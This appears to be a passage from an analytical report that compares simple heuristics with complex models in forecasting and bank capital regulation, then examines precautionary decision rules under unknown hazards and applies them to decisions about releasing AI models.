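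Methods that used machine learning then began to win the competitions. The M4 competition in 2018 covered 100,000 series, and its winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent observations more weight. Entries that used machine learning alone did worse than a plain average of three classical methods. In the M5 competition in 2020, teams forecast daily sales of Walmart products, and machine learning took the top places outright. The winner's error was about 22% lower than that of the best classical benchmark, but that benchmark still beat more than 90% of the 5,507 teams.

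Current forecasting models such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, both updated in 2025, learn from huge collections of time series and then forecast an unfamiliar one without any fitting. On public benchmarks, they usually beat classical methods fitted to each series separately, so Green and Armstrong's conclusion no longer holds as a general claim about forecasting. Their success still fits the statistics of bias and variance, because a model trained on thousands of similar products has a well-informed prior for one with a short sales history.

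These contests compare one formula with another, but people assessing a new technology often rely on expert judgement, and simple formulas have a stronger record against experts. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* describes a review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared formulas with experts. The formula was better in 63, the expert in 8, and the rest were ties. Many of the formulas in this literature are forms of tallying. Formulas do better partly because they are consistent, whereas nine radiologists who judged the same ulcers twice contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. However, a complex formula is equally consistent, and most of these comparisons took place in stable conditions.

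### One data point against Google

Google Flu Trends used people's web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, it made headlines in February 2013 for predicting more than double the share that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported. The recency heuristic uses a single data point, predicting that this week's share will equal the most recent one. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that this heuristic was more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

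The comparison ran from March 2007 to August 2015. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* recounts that Google's system underestimated the spread of flu in the summer of 2009, when swine flu broke out unexpectedly. Google updated the system three times and shut it down in 2015. *The Parable of Google Flu* calls the system's large errors "largely avoidable", so a better-run system might have beaten the heuristic.

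In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle accepts that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but she doubts that simplicity explains the result and suggests that adaptability may matter more. Suppose flu visits jump from 2% to 4% of all visits and stay there. The recency heuristic is wrong for one week. A rule that averages the last ten weeks needs ten weeks to catch up, and a rule that always predicts 2% never does. All three rules are simple, so simplicity can't explain why the recency heuristic does better here.

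In their reply to the commentaries, Katsikopoulos and colleagues add a second rule, which predicts that the latest trend will continue. This helps when an epidemic is growing steadily, but neither rule can warn of an outbreak before the first cases appear. That limitation hardly matters to a clinic planning next week's staffing, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to prevent the first event.

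### Two measures of a bank's capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that it does not owe to depositors or lenders. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the losses, and once it is gone the bank is insolvent. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital, which they can define using either of two ratios. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio is capital divided by total assets weighted by how risky each one seems.

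Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, assigned the weights by a few broad categories in 1988. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, mortgages 50%, and the safest government bonds zero. Banks needed capital equal to at least 8% of their weighted assets. The table shows a bank with 4 in capital and 100 in assets, before and after it sells its government bonds and lends the money to companies.

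| Assets | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages, 20 in corporate loans | 4/100 = 4% | 4/(0 + 20 + 20) = 10% |
| 40 in mortgages, 60 in corporate loans | 4/100 = 4% | 4/(20 + 60) = 5% |

The change lowers the bank's risk-weighted ratio below the 8% minimum but does not affect its leverage ratio. The risk-weighted ratio, however, is only as reliable as its weights. If the government bonds in the first row lost a tenth of their value, the bank's capital would be gone, even though the rule had treated those bonds as riskless.

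Basel II, a revised agreement in 2004, let banks use their own models to set capital if regulators approved. A bank groups its borrowers into grades, estimates the probability that borrowers in each grade will default within a year, and enters the results in a formula. If the formula's assumptions are right, losses exceed capital only once in 1,000 years. Within a generation, the number of calculations for a large bank grew from fewer than ten to hundreds of thousands or even millions.

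Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England criticised this trend in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without knowing any physics, and they thought bank regulators should work in a similar way. According to the Bank's summary of the speech, Haldane argues that complexity in finance creates uncertainty instead of calculable risk, and that "you do not fight complexity with complexity". A summary by Investment Office says their proposals included that regulators should be more sceptical of banks' internal models, use standardised measures on broad classes of assets, and put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with risk-weighted capital.

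### Capital rules in simulated histories

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) tested part of this argument by simulation in *Taking uncertainty seriously*. The team was made up of psychologists, including Gigerenzer, and Bank of England economists. They cut records of corporate bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 into overlapping ten-year blocks, then drew blocks at random to build 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. They then applied three sets of capital rules to a typical large UK bank's corporate loans.

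Basel I, the simplest, required £8 of capital for every £100 of loans, whoever the borrower was. The standardised version of Basel II required a fixed amount between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. The third approach was a stylised version of the banks' own models, which re-estimated default probabilities every year from the previous five years of data, the shortest period the rules allowed.

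Across the whole portfolio, losses never exceeded capital under either set of fixed charges. Under the models, losses exceeded capital in about 1% of years, ten times the intended rate. Part of this difference arose because the models required only about two-thirds as much capital. But when the researchers scaled the standardised charges down to require the same average capital as the models, those charges still did better.

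The models failed because their data covered too few years and defaults come in waves. If each year has a one-in-20 chance of a wave, a five-year window has a 77% chance of containing none (0.95⁵), and a 20-year window still has a 36% chance. During calm years the estimated default probability falls and required capital falls with it, so the bank holds too little when the next wave comes. In the simulations, the models needed roughly 20 years of data to reach their intended failure rate. The researchers also ran an artificial process in which they could make extreme losses more common without changing the average or the variance. The models tended to do worse as extreme losses became more common.

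Fixed charges did badly on the riskiest loans, to companies with the lowest credit ratings. Losses exceeded Basel I's £8 in 30% of years, but exceeded the models' requirements, which were two to three times as high, in about 6%. The simple rule was less cautious than the models here because it ignored credit ratings, the one fact that would have shown the danger.

Combining the two approaches gave the most useful result. The models did better when the researchers added a simple floor, which kept every estimated default probability at or above half its long-run average. With the floor, losses exceeded the models' capital only on the lowest-rated loans, where the number and size of the shortfalls fell by about a third. The models also generally needed less capital than the standardised charges.

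The simulation is limited because no simulated year could be worse than the worst year between 1920 and 2011, and because the simulated banks did not react to the rules. Aikman and colleagues stress that in reality Basel I left banks dangerously short of capital. The simulation supports fixed charges as a way to divide capital requirements among loans, but it doesn't show that the total capital Basel I required was enough to keep banks safe.

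### Which banks failed

For the second test, Aikman and colleagues collected data on 116 real banks in 25 countries, nearly all the world's banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed, counting many that would have collapsed without a government rescue. For each of 11 indicators, the researchers looked for the cutoff that best separated the failures from the survivors. They scored each cutoff by subtracting the share of survivors it wrongly flagged (the false-alarm rate) from the share of failures it caught (the hit rate), so a perfect indicator would score 1 and a useless one 0.

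| Indicator at the end of 2006 | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 0.40 |
| Amount of wholesale funding | 0.40 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 0.34 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio (Basel I) | 0.22 |
| Growth in total assets | 0.20 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.14 |
| Liquid assets as a share of total assets | 0.14 |

Wholesale funding is money borrowed from financial institutions and markets, and it can disappear quickly in a panic. The net stable funding ratio is a more complex measure of the same danger, with separate weights for many kinds of asset and debt. In both cases, the weights that regulators had added to improve the measure made it a worse predictor. But asset growth and the share of liquid assets are also simple measures, and they ranked near the bottom, so choosing the right thing to measure mattered more than measuring it simply.

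A leverage ratio below 4.15% identified 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived. The researchers chose that cutoff knowing which banks had failed, so it looks more accurate than one chosen in 2006 would have been.

Other studies give the leverage ratio qualified support. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted the failure of large banks better than the risk-weighted ratio did. For smaller banks, both ratios mattered. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task*, used US bank data from 2000 to 2018 and found that logistic regression and three machine-learning methods performed best. So complex models can do well when there are enough failures to learn from. Their analysis also suggested that current capital minimums are too low, so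 the complex models supported more caution in this case.

### A tree with four questions

Supervisors rarely want to judge a bank on one number. A fast-and-frugal tree combines several by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, each of which can settle the matter. Doctors have used one to decide which patients with chest pain need intensive care. Aikman and colleagues built this one for banks:

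1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, red flag.
2. Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, green flag.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, green flag. If not, red flag.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its other figures looked healthy, and a regression would have weighed them against the low ratio and perhaps given a weaker warning. UBS later needed a government rescue. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions, misses a green flag at the third because it had too much wholesale funding, and gets one at the fourth. The bank failed partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covered.

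Over the whole sample, the tree caught 82% of the failures but wrongly flagged 50% of the survivors. Compared with the leverage ratio alone, it would catch about three more of the 42 failing banks and wrongly flag about 11 more of the 74 sound ones. Using the tree instead is worthwhile only if missing a failure does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, which is very likely true for a supervisor deciding which banks to inspect more closely.

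The researchers compared the tree with logistic regression by fitting both to a random 70% of the banks and testing them on the rest, 1,000 times. With all four indicators, regression beat trees built by an algorithm but not the tree built by judgement. When the researchers left out the wholesale funding indicator, the algorithm's trees tended to do better than regression. These results are close to a tie, and both methods had the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers had picked the indicators from those that did best in the same crisis. The tree's clearest advantage is that a supervisor can show a bank's managers exactly why it flagged the bank.

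### Gaming a simple ratio

A bank that must meet only a leverage ratio has a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones, as in the earlier table, because its expected profit rises while its required capital stays the same. Regulators gave a similar reason for replacing Basel I, which gave mortgages the same weight regardless of the borrower and so encouraged banks to keep the riskiest loans.

A rule that did well on data from before it was adopted may do worse afterwards, and the bank failure data provide some evidence for this. The leverage ratio predicted failure less well among US banks, which already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis. One explanation is that an indicator becomes less predictive once banks have a reason to manage it.

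Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will try to game any rule, and that complex rules make this harder to detect. A bank that uses its own model can look for versions that lower its capital requirements. Some European banks' risk weights on mortgages fell as low as 5%, and regulators in Sweden and Norway responded with floors of 25% and 35%. Using several simple indicators together also makes it harder for a bank to satisfy the rule while becoming riskier.

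Trapanese (2022), in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and systemic risk*, describes a trade-off between simple and complex rules. Simple rules are transparent and harder to game but may measure risk badly, while complex ones follow risk more closely but are more exposed to errors in the model. The final Basel III agreement of 2017 combines the two by keeping risk weights and internal models and adding a leverage ratio and floors on the capital requirements that the models can produce. Trapanese supports this but warns against treating simplicity as a goal in itself or as an excuse for weaker rules. The combination makes sense because the leverage ratio doesn't reflect a shift into risky assets, and the risk-weighted ratio understates the risk of assets that only look safe.

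### From banks to AI catastrophe

Most of these tests score accuracy or average returns, but releasing a dangerous model can do far more harm than holding back a safe one. In the earlier example, a safe release gains 1 and a catastrophe loses 99. Suppose that 3 models in 100 are dangerous. A developer who calls every model safe is right 97 times but ends up with 97 − 297 = −200. A developer who holds back the 3 dangerous models and 40 safe ones is right only 60 times but ends up with +57. A rule's accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether a developer should use it. The bank-failure tests come closest to providing the evidence needed, because Aikman and colleagues also compared their trees with regression under different weights for missed failures and false alarms.

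The tests also depend on feedback. Investors see returns every month, and flu forecasters see new figures every week. Bank supervisors get much less feedback. *Forecasting Bank Leverage* points out that standard models of bank failure can't be estimated in periods when few or no banks fail. AI developers have the same problem, and a record of safe releases proves little. If every release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer would still have a 5% chance of getting through 300 releases without one. Gathering that much evidence would therefore mean taking a 95% chance of catastrophe.

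The lack of feedback weakens both expected-value estimates and cautious rules. The 4.15% cutoff for banks came from 42 failures, but there are no failures on which to base a cutoff for AI, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. There is also no large collection of similar cases to learn from, like the thousands of related products that let machine learning win at forecasting Walmart's sales.

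Most of the winning rules are not cautious, either. An investor who follows 1/N can put everything into shares. A forecaster who uses the recency heuristic predicts that nothing will change. A minimum leverage ratio of 3% is as simple as one of 15% but gives less protection.

The floor under the banks' models is the main exception, because it is simple and can only increase the capital a bank must hold. A similar rule for AI would let a developer's risk estimate add safeguards but never reduce them below a fixed minimum. In the simulations, bank models with a floor were as safe as the standardised charges on most loans and generally needed less capital. But the researchers had about ninety years of default data to set the floor.

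## Precaution when some hazards are unknown

The banks knew from their default records what kind of loss to guard against, but someone assessing a new technology may not. Grant and Quiggin model a person who suspects that the analysis leaves out a hazard but can't say what it is. In their model, whether caution is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the hidden hazard is and partly on whether there is an easy way to look for it.

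### Learning from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin's decision-maker expects further surprises because she has had them before. They call this reasoning historical induction. It supports a claim if she believes the claim was true at some time in the past and does not believe it was ever false. After a single surprise, the claim "there are possibilities I am unaware of" always meets this condition, because the surprise shows that it was true beforehand and no experience can show that it was ever false.

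She can also learn from watching other people. In a companion paper, *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that someone who sees everyone else overlooking things should expect to be overlooking things too.

This reasoning is a bit too easy, because someone who was surprised once in 1,000 decisions passes the test as easily as someone who was surprised 900 times. Grant and Quiggin accept that their kind of induction gives no probabilities. It also doesn't show whether the missing possibilities matter for the decision at hand. The companion paper addresses this with a "Small World Principle", which lets people treat their analysis as complete when what remains of the decision is simple enough. An engineer approving the fiftieth bridge of a standard design could reasonably do this, but a developer releasing a model more capable than any before it probably could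 not. The paper doesn't define "simple enough" and leaves people to judge it from experience.

### Two precautionary rules

Suppose an official has to approve or reject a project and can pay for a study first. The project is either a low-damage type, whose only hazard she already knows about, or a high-damage type, which has a much worse hazard that is missing from her analysis. The study reveals the type, but not whether the damage will happen. If she approves the project without a study, she learns of the hidden hazard only when the damage occurs.

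Grant and Quiggin state two rules for her. Both assume she has a secure option, which here means rejecting the project without a study. The strong rule excludes every course of action open to unfavourable surprises. The modified rule allows such a course if it includes a fallback option, a way to retreat with a known, limited loss.

The strong rule excludes even the study, because the study might find a serious hazard. The official would then reject the project and be worse off, by the price of the study, than if she had rejected it at the start. Grant and Quiggin find it "somewhat perverse" for a cautious rule to forbid finding out more. The modified rule allows the study, because the official can still reject the project afterwards and knows in advance that she would then lose at most the price of the study.

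### The value of looking first

Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 20% chance of causing damage. The damage is 10 if the project is of the low-damage type and 100 if it is of the high-damage type. The study costs 1. Let q be the probability that the project is of the high-damage type. An observer who knows about both types would calculate these expected payoffs:

approve without a study: 10 − 0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 8 − 18q

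reject without a study: 0

study, then approve only the low-damage type: (1 − q) × (10 − 2) − 1 = 8(1 − q) − 1

| Probability of the high-damage type (q) | Approve without a study | Reject | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −8.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Strong precaution beats approval without a study only when q is above 4/9 (about 44%). Studying first is the best of the three whenever q is between 10% and 87.5%. The official can't calculate q, but she doesn't need to if she is fairly confident that it lies in that range. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that the modified rule beats the strong one whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. The example shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

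The range depends on the cost of the study. If it costs 3 instead of 1, studying first is best only when q is between 30% and 62.5%. If it costs more than about 4.4, studying first is never best, and the official's best option is to approve or reject without a study.

The assumption that the study always reveals a project's type is less realistic. Suppose the study detects only a share d of high-damage projects, and the official approves the rest by mistake. The payoff from studying first becomes 7 − 18q + 10qd. When q is 0.5, this equals 5d − 2, so a study that catches fewer than 40% of high-damage projects leaves her worse off than rejecting everything. If it catches fewer than 20%, she does worse than if she had approved everything without a study, because she pays for the study and still approves nearly everything.

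This seriously limits the argument, because investigators mostly find what they look for. A toxicologist who tests whether a chemical causes cancer may learn nothing about its effect on the ozone layer. Similarly, people who test an AI model before release may miss dangers that aren't on their list if they check only for those that are. The modified rule therefore works best when a study can reveal hazards its designers didn't anticipate, for instance through a small, closely observed trial.

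### Why caution looks like a waste beforehand

Before any study, the official knows only about the low-damage type. She calculates that approving the project is worth 10 − 2 = 8, studying it first is worth 7, and rejecting it is worth 0. The study seems to waste 1, because she can't think of any result that would change her decision.

This would be true with other numbers too, because by her own estimates no rule can beat the option with the highest expected value. Her reason for following a precautionary rule has to be something outside the calculation, namely her experience that such calculations are incomplete.

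Grant and Quiggin compare the rule to advice from someone who understands the whole problem, given to someone who can follow the advice but not the full reasoning. Experience may not make the rule look better, though, because many of her studies will find nothing. If q is 0.2, four in five will end with an approval she would have given anyway, and her colleagues could easily conclude that the studies are a waste of money.

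The same feature makes the rule easy to abuse. Someone who wants to block a project for other reasons can appeal to hazards that nobody has thought of, and no opponent can show that those are harmless. A record of surprises in similar projects gives both sides evidence to argue over. Grant and Quiggin assume that the official has such a record, but they don't model it, and its contents depend heavily on which past projects she counts as similar.

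### When rejecting is not safe either

If no option is secure, the strong rule may exclude all of them, which is the common complaint that precaution paralyses decision-makers. For Grant and Quiggin, a secure option can still carry hazards that the official has already listed and given probabilities, as long as its result doesn't depend on hazards she has missed.

Suppose that rejecting the project also exposes people to something unforeseen, with an expected loss of 2, perhaps because a competitor goes ahead with a worse version. Rejecting is now worth −2, and studying first is worth 7 − 10q, because its fallback, rejection, is no longer harmless. Neither rule strictly applies any more, since both require a secure option, but an informed observer would still prefer studying first whenever q is between 12.5% and 90%. The case for blanket rejection is weaker than before, because it now beats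 approval without a study only when q is above 5/9, up from 4/9.

### Who pays for the study

In practice, a company rather than the official usually runs the project. The company proposes it, collects the benefit and pays for any study, while the public bears the damage. Grant and Quiggin extend their model to this case.

If the official approves every project that nobody has shown to be dangerous, the company has no reason to commission a study, which would cost it 1 and could only turn an approval into a rejection. With q at 0.5, the company gains 10, but society, including the company, loses 1 on average. If the official rejects any project that comes without a study, the company expects to gain 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 from commissioning one, so it does. Society then gains 3 on average.

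In the model, placing the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity gives the company a reason to look for hazards that neither side knows about. The company has a stronger incentive to commission the study than a single decision-maker would, because it ignores the known damage to other people. However, the model assumes that the official sees the study's true result. A real company that gains 10 from an approval and nothing from a rejection would prefer a study that misses the hazard.

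### Putting a weight on the unknown

Grant and Quiggin leave unknown hazards out of the official's calculation and add a separate rule for them, whereas the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski include them in the calculation. Their paper *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* adds a residual state to the list of possible states of the world, to represent everything the list leaves out. It also gives each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully the decision-maker counts that state as possible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so she can raise one without lowering the others.

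Dominitz and Manski give an example of how strange the usual approach can get. A 2005 study by Cogley and Sargent modelled the US Federal Reserve as choosing among three theories of the economy, starting in 1960, when economists had not yet developed two of them. The study gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%, as though central bankers in 1959 had already heard of them and thought them unlikely. Dominitz and Manski would put the two theories in the residual state.

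Nobody knows how an option would turn out in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski ask only for bounds on the difference between options. Suppose the official thinks that if something unlisted happens, rejecting the project will turn out 20 to 90 better than approving it. This corresponds to unforeseen damage of 30 to 100, less the benefit of 10. Let m be the weight she gives the residual state, and let the weights on the two listed outcomes be 0.8 for no damage and 0.2 for damage of 10.

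Under weighted expected welfare, she multiplies each payoff by its weight and adds up the results. On the listed outcomes, approval is ahead by 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Rejection is certain to win if even the smallest advantage in the residual state makes up for this:

20m ≥ 8, so m is at least 0.4

Approval is certain to win if even the largest advantage doesn't:

90m ≤ 8, so m is at most about 0.09

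Between 0.09 and 0.4 the method gives no ranking, and she needs some other rule to decide.

Under weighted minimax regret, she multiplies each regret by its weight, then compares the options' largest weighted regrets. For rejecting the project, the largest is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which occurs if there is no damage. For approving it, the largest occurs in the residual state and could reach 90m. She therefore rejects the project once m passes 0.09. Minimax regret leads her to the safe option much sooner here because it uses only the worse end of the range.

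Unlike a bare appeal to caution, these thresholds show how large a worry about the unknown must be to change the decision. But someone still has to supply the weight and the bounds. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find the weight hard to choose, and they plan to interview decision-makers to see whether the idea is usable. The bounds matter even more, because by setting the lower bound at 20, the official has already assumed that every surprise will be bad.

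Dominitz and Manski also tried a weighted version of maximin but set it aside because of two defects. One is that a state the decision-maker considers impossible can make all the options tie. If all payoffs are positive, a state with a weight of zero gives every option a weighted payoff of zero, which is then each option's worst result.

The other defect is that giving more weight to a state can make maximin reject the option that does best in that state. Suppose option A has payoffs of 10 in the first state and 3 in the second, while option B has payoffs of 8 and 6. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the weighted payoffs are 2 and 3 for A and 1.6 and 6 for B, so maximin picks A, because its worst payoff is 2 and B's is 1.6. If the first weight rises to 1, the worst payoffs become 3 for A and 6 for B, so maximin switches to B even though A is better in the state that gained weight.

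Dominitz and Manski's example of this second defect fails because it assumes that every payoff is negative, and a higher weight makes a negative payoff worse. The reversal needs positive payoffs. Weighted maximin therefore avoids both defects if the decision-maker counts every outcome as a loss, which is a natural way to think about catastrophes. The method is still awkward because its answer can depend on where she puts zero on the scale.

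### The expected-value case for waiting

Once the official knows that q is about 0.5, she no longer needs a precautionary rule, because ordinary expected-value reasoning favors studying first. The same reasoning can favor waiting. If a year's delay would cost 1 and reveal the project's type, it would be worth exactly as much as the study. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value". Grant and Quiggin note that one tradition defends precaution as a correction for risk analyses that omit option value.

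Waiting is valuable because some decisions are hard to reverse. Suppose the official could approve the project, learn its type after a tenth of its life and shut it down if it turned out to be the high-damage type. If benefits and damage both build up evenly over time, this is worth

0.1 × (8 − 18q) + 0.9 × 8(1 − q) = 8 − 9q

With q at 0.5, that is 3.5, which beats the 3 she would get from studying first. If she can really withdraw the project, releasing it and watching closely may be better than holding it back. If she can't, she gets the −1 from approving it blind. Withdrawing it also doesn't help if all the damage happens at the start.

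Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools adopting chatbots such as ChatGPT, which may then be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable system also does more harm if it goes wrong.

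It seems obvious that people who expect to learn more about a danger should be more careful in the meantime. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that this is not always true. They consider a society that consumes a product in two periods, c₁ and then c₂. The product may turn out to be toxic, and part of what people consume in the first period is still there in the second. If x is the unknown toxicity and d the share that remains, the damage in the second period is

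x × (d × c₁ + c₂)

They then compare two societies that face the same risk, but scientists in only one of them will report on x before the second period. Expecting that report affects c₁ in two opposite ways. People can adapt once they know more, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to limit consumption now. But they will also consume more if the news is good, which makes their exposure to the risk more variable and gives them a reason to build up a reserve.

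The second effect wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much they save when the future becomes more uncertain. In a standard type of utility function with a single risk-aversion parameter g, someone with wealth w has risk aversion g/w and prudence (g + 1)/w, so the condition is

g + 1 > 2g, or g < 1

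Published estimates of g range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle whether expected research should make people more careful than they already are. The condition concerns only that change in care, and a society with a high g may already be very careful.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason for care, because people may learn too late that they have already consumed more in total than they should have. In a numerical example with g at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues let research shift the odds between two levels of toxicity from 50:50 to 70:30 either way. The prospect of this research cut the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When they also ruled out undoing past consumption, the best level fell below 2. With g at 2, the prospect of research and irreversibility had opposite effects, and the overall effect was ambiguous.

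In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep options open under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because of these other effects. Their conclusion applies mainly to decisions about how much of something, such as fossil fuels, to use over many years. Gollier and colleagues cite work from 1974 showing that irreversibility does favour the more flexible choice for a decision-maker who simply adds up expected values, as in the release examples.

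Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses option value to argue that governments should often wait to see where problems arise before regulating AI, since early rules may be badly designed. Gollier and colleagues describe a similar result from climate economics, in which a country that invests in pollution control can't get its money back if the damage turns out to be small. Option value favours whichever step is easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though it may take years, but a developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them. The comparison is much closer for AI systems that run only on the developer's own computers.

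### Ignoring distant effects altogether

In all these arguments, the unknown is a reason to hold back or look harder. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about everyday decisions. They start from the view that most of the expected value of almost any action lies in its effects on the far future, because so many people could live then. If so, even getting up early could have enormous effects on the far future, and nobody knows whether they would be good or bad.

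They reject several solutions to this problem. Gathering more evidence is itself an action with unknown effects. Assigning exact probabilities makes the decision depend on differences that no one can judge. If getting up early had one chance in ten quadrillion of preventing a catastrophe, and sleeping in had one in a hundred trillion, sleeping in would come out ahead in the calculation. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help, because nobody can tell whether these chances fall below the cutoff.

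Their own solution is to ask how a sensible person should decide, rather than which action is best. One reason for such a person to leave out distant effects is that working them out takes time, which isn't worth spending on a decision like when to get up. The other reason concerns bias and variance. A forecast of the far future needs many variables and untested assumptions, and nobody can check it against results. Leaving those effects out may therefore give better decisions even for someone with unlimited time.

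The statistical argument for ignoring information also applies to speculative dangers, which is a problem for anyone who cites research on heuristics in support of precaution. An official who follows that argument might ignore an unlisted hazard, approve the project for its visible benefits and defend the decision as a robust heuristic.

Thorstad and Mogensen would not apply this to every decision. They argue that someone giving away a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects, while someone giving away $500 should use a much simpler model or leave the choice to a larger organisation. However, they say only that people with large resources can "probably" do better with detailed models. Releasing a powerful AI model is clearly closer to the billion-dollar case. The high stakes justify the effort of building a better model, but they don't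 reduce the variance of a model that nobody can test.

Heuristics may also be unreliable when some hazards are unknown. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why a strategy that copes well with unforeseen effects in everyday life should cope equally well with effects on the far future. People have seen the everyday results many times but have never seen the distant ones. The same question applies to precautionary rules, although if a release went wrong within a few years, there would at least be a record of it.

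### Are surprises mostly bad?

Grant and Quiggin's case for caution depends on most surprises being unpleasant. If they are, an analysis limited to known risks makes poorly understood projects look better than they are. If most surprises are pleasant, the analysis undervalues those projects, and a good rule would encourage the official to take more chances.

Grant and Quiggin work through a case of this kind in their companion paper. A funder chooses between a development project with well-understood results and several research projects that look slightly worse. They propose that the funder choose the research project that looks best, as long as its expected loss stays within a fixed budget. This rule does better than maximising expected value if unforeseen discoveries are worth more than the budget on average and tend to be most valuable in the projects that already look best. Their recommendation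 is bolder than the one for the official, although the funder is just as unaware.

An advanced AI model could bring surprises of both kinds, since it might help someone discover a drug that nobody was looking for or help someone else build a weapon. Suppose that approving a project of either type also brings unforeseen benefits worth k on average. With q at 0.5, the payoffs become

approve without a study: −1 + k

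reject: 0

study first: 3 + 0.5k

Blanket rejection now does worse than blind approval once k exceeds 1, a tenth of the project's known benefit. Studying first does better than blind approval until k reaches 8. The strong rule therefore depends heavily on the assumption that surprises are bad, and the modified rule much less, because under it half of the projects still go ahead and produce their unforeseen benefits.

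Dominitz and Manski's bounds lead to a similar result. If the official thinks that, in the residual state, rejection could yield up to 90 more welfare or 50 less than approval, weighted expected welfare no longer guarantees that rejection is right at any weight on that state. Under minimax regret, she still rejects once the weight passes 0.09. But if rejection could yield up to 120 less, she approves at every weight. The choice then depends on whether she imagines larger unforeseen harms or larger unforeseen benefits, and she has little evidence about either.

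Grant and Quiggin do not count good and bad surprises, so their premise remains an assumption. There are some reasons to believe it in the case of AI. A company promoting a product has a strong incentive to search for its benefits and a much weaker one to search for its harms, so the harms are more likely to be overlooked. Delay also mostly postpones unforeseen benefits, while an unforeseen catastrophe may be permanent. If a developer holds a model back for a year and then releases it, people mostly get the unexpected drug a year late. Patients who die in the meantime lose out, but the overall loss is smaller than if the drug never arrived. This argument supports delay much better than it supports a lasting ban, which would give up the unforeseen benefits for good.

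## Is precaution incoherent?

So far, this report has judged precautionary rules by their results. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. He proved that it conflicts with other conditions most people would want a decision rule to meet, though not that it contradicts itself. The conflict appears when someone faces a series of options, each a little more useful and a little more dangerous than the last, which fairly describes successive AI models.

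### Peterson's conditions

Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones, where "fatal" just means bad enough to call for precaution. He doesn't assume exact probabilities, only that some outcomes are more likely than others. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of Peterson's stronger theorem. In plain words, they are:

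- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the decision-maker prefers the other act. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Trade-offs: a better chance of a good outcome can exactly make up for some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a fatal one.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the decision-maker does not prefer the other.
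- Order: the decision-maker can rank any two acts, and someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Decision theorists call this last requirement transitivity.

Suppose "sufficiently more likely" means at least one percentage point more likely, and a developer is choosing between three versions of a model.

| Version | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
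| A | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| B | 1.6% | 58.4% | 40% |
| C | 2.2% | 27.8% | 70% |

The developer thinks a 30-point better chance of a large benefit makes up for an extra 0.6 points of risk. So B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as B, and by transitivity C is at least as good as A. But C is 1.2 points more likely than A to cause a catastrophe, so the precaution condition requires the developer to prefer A to C.

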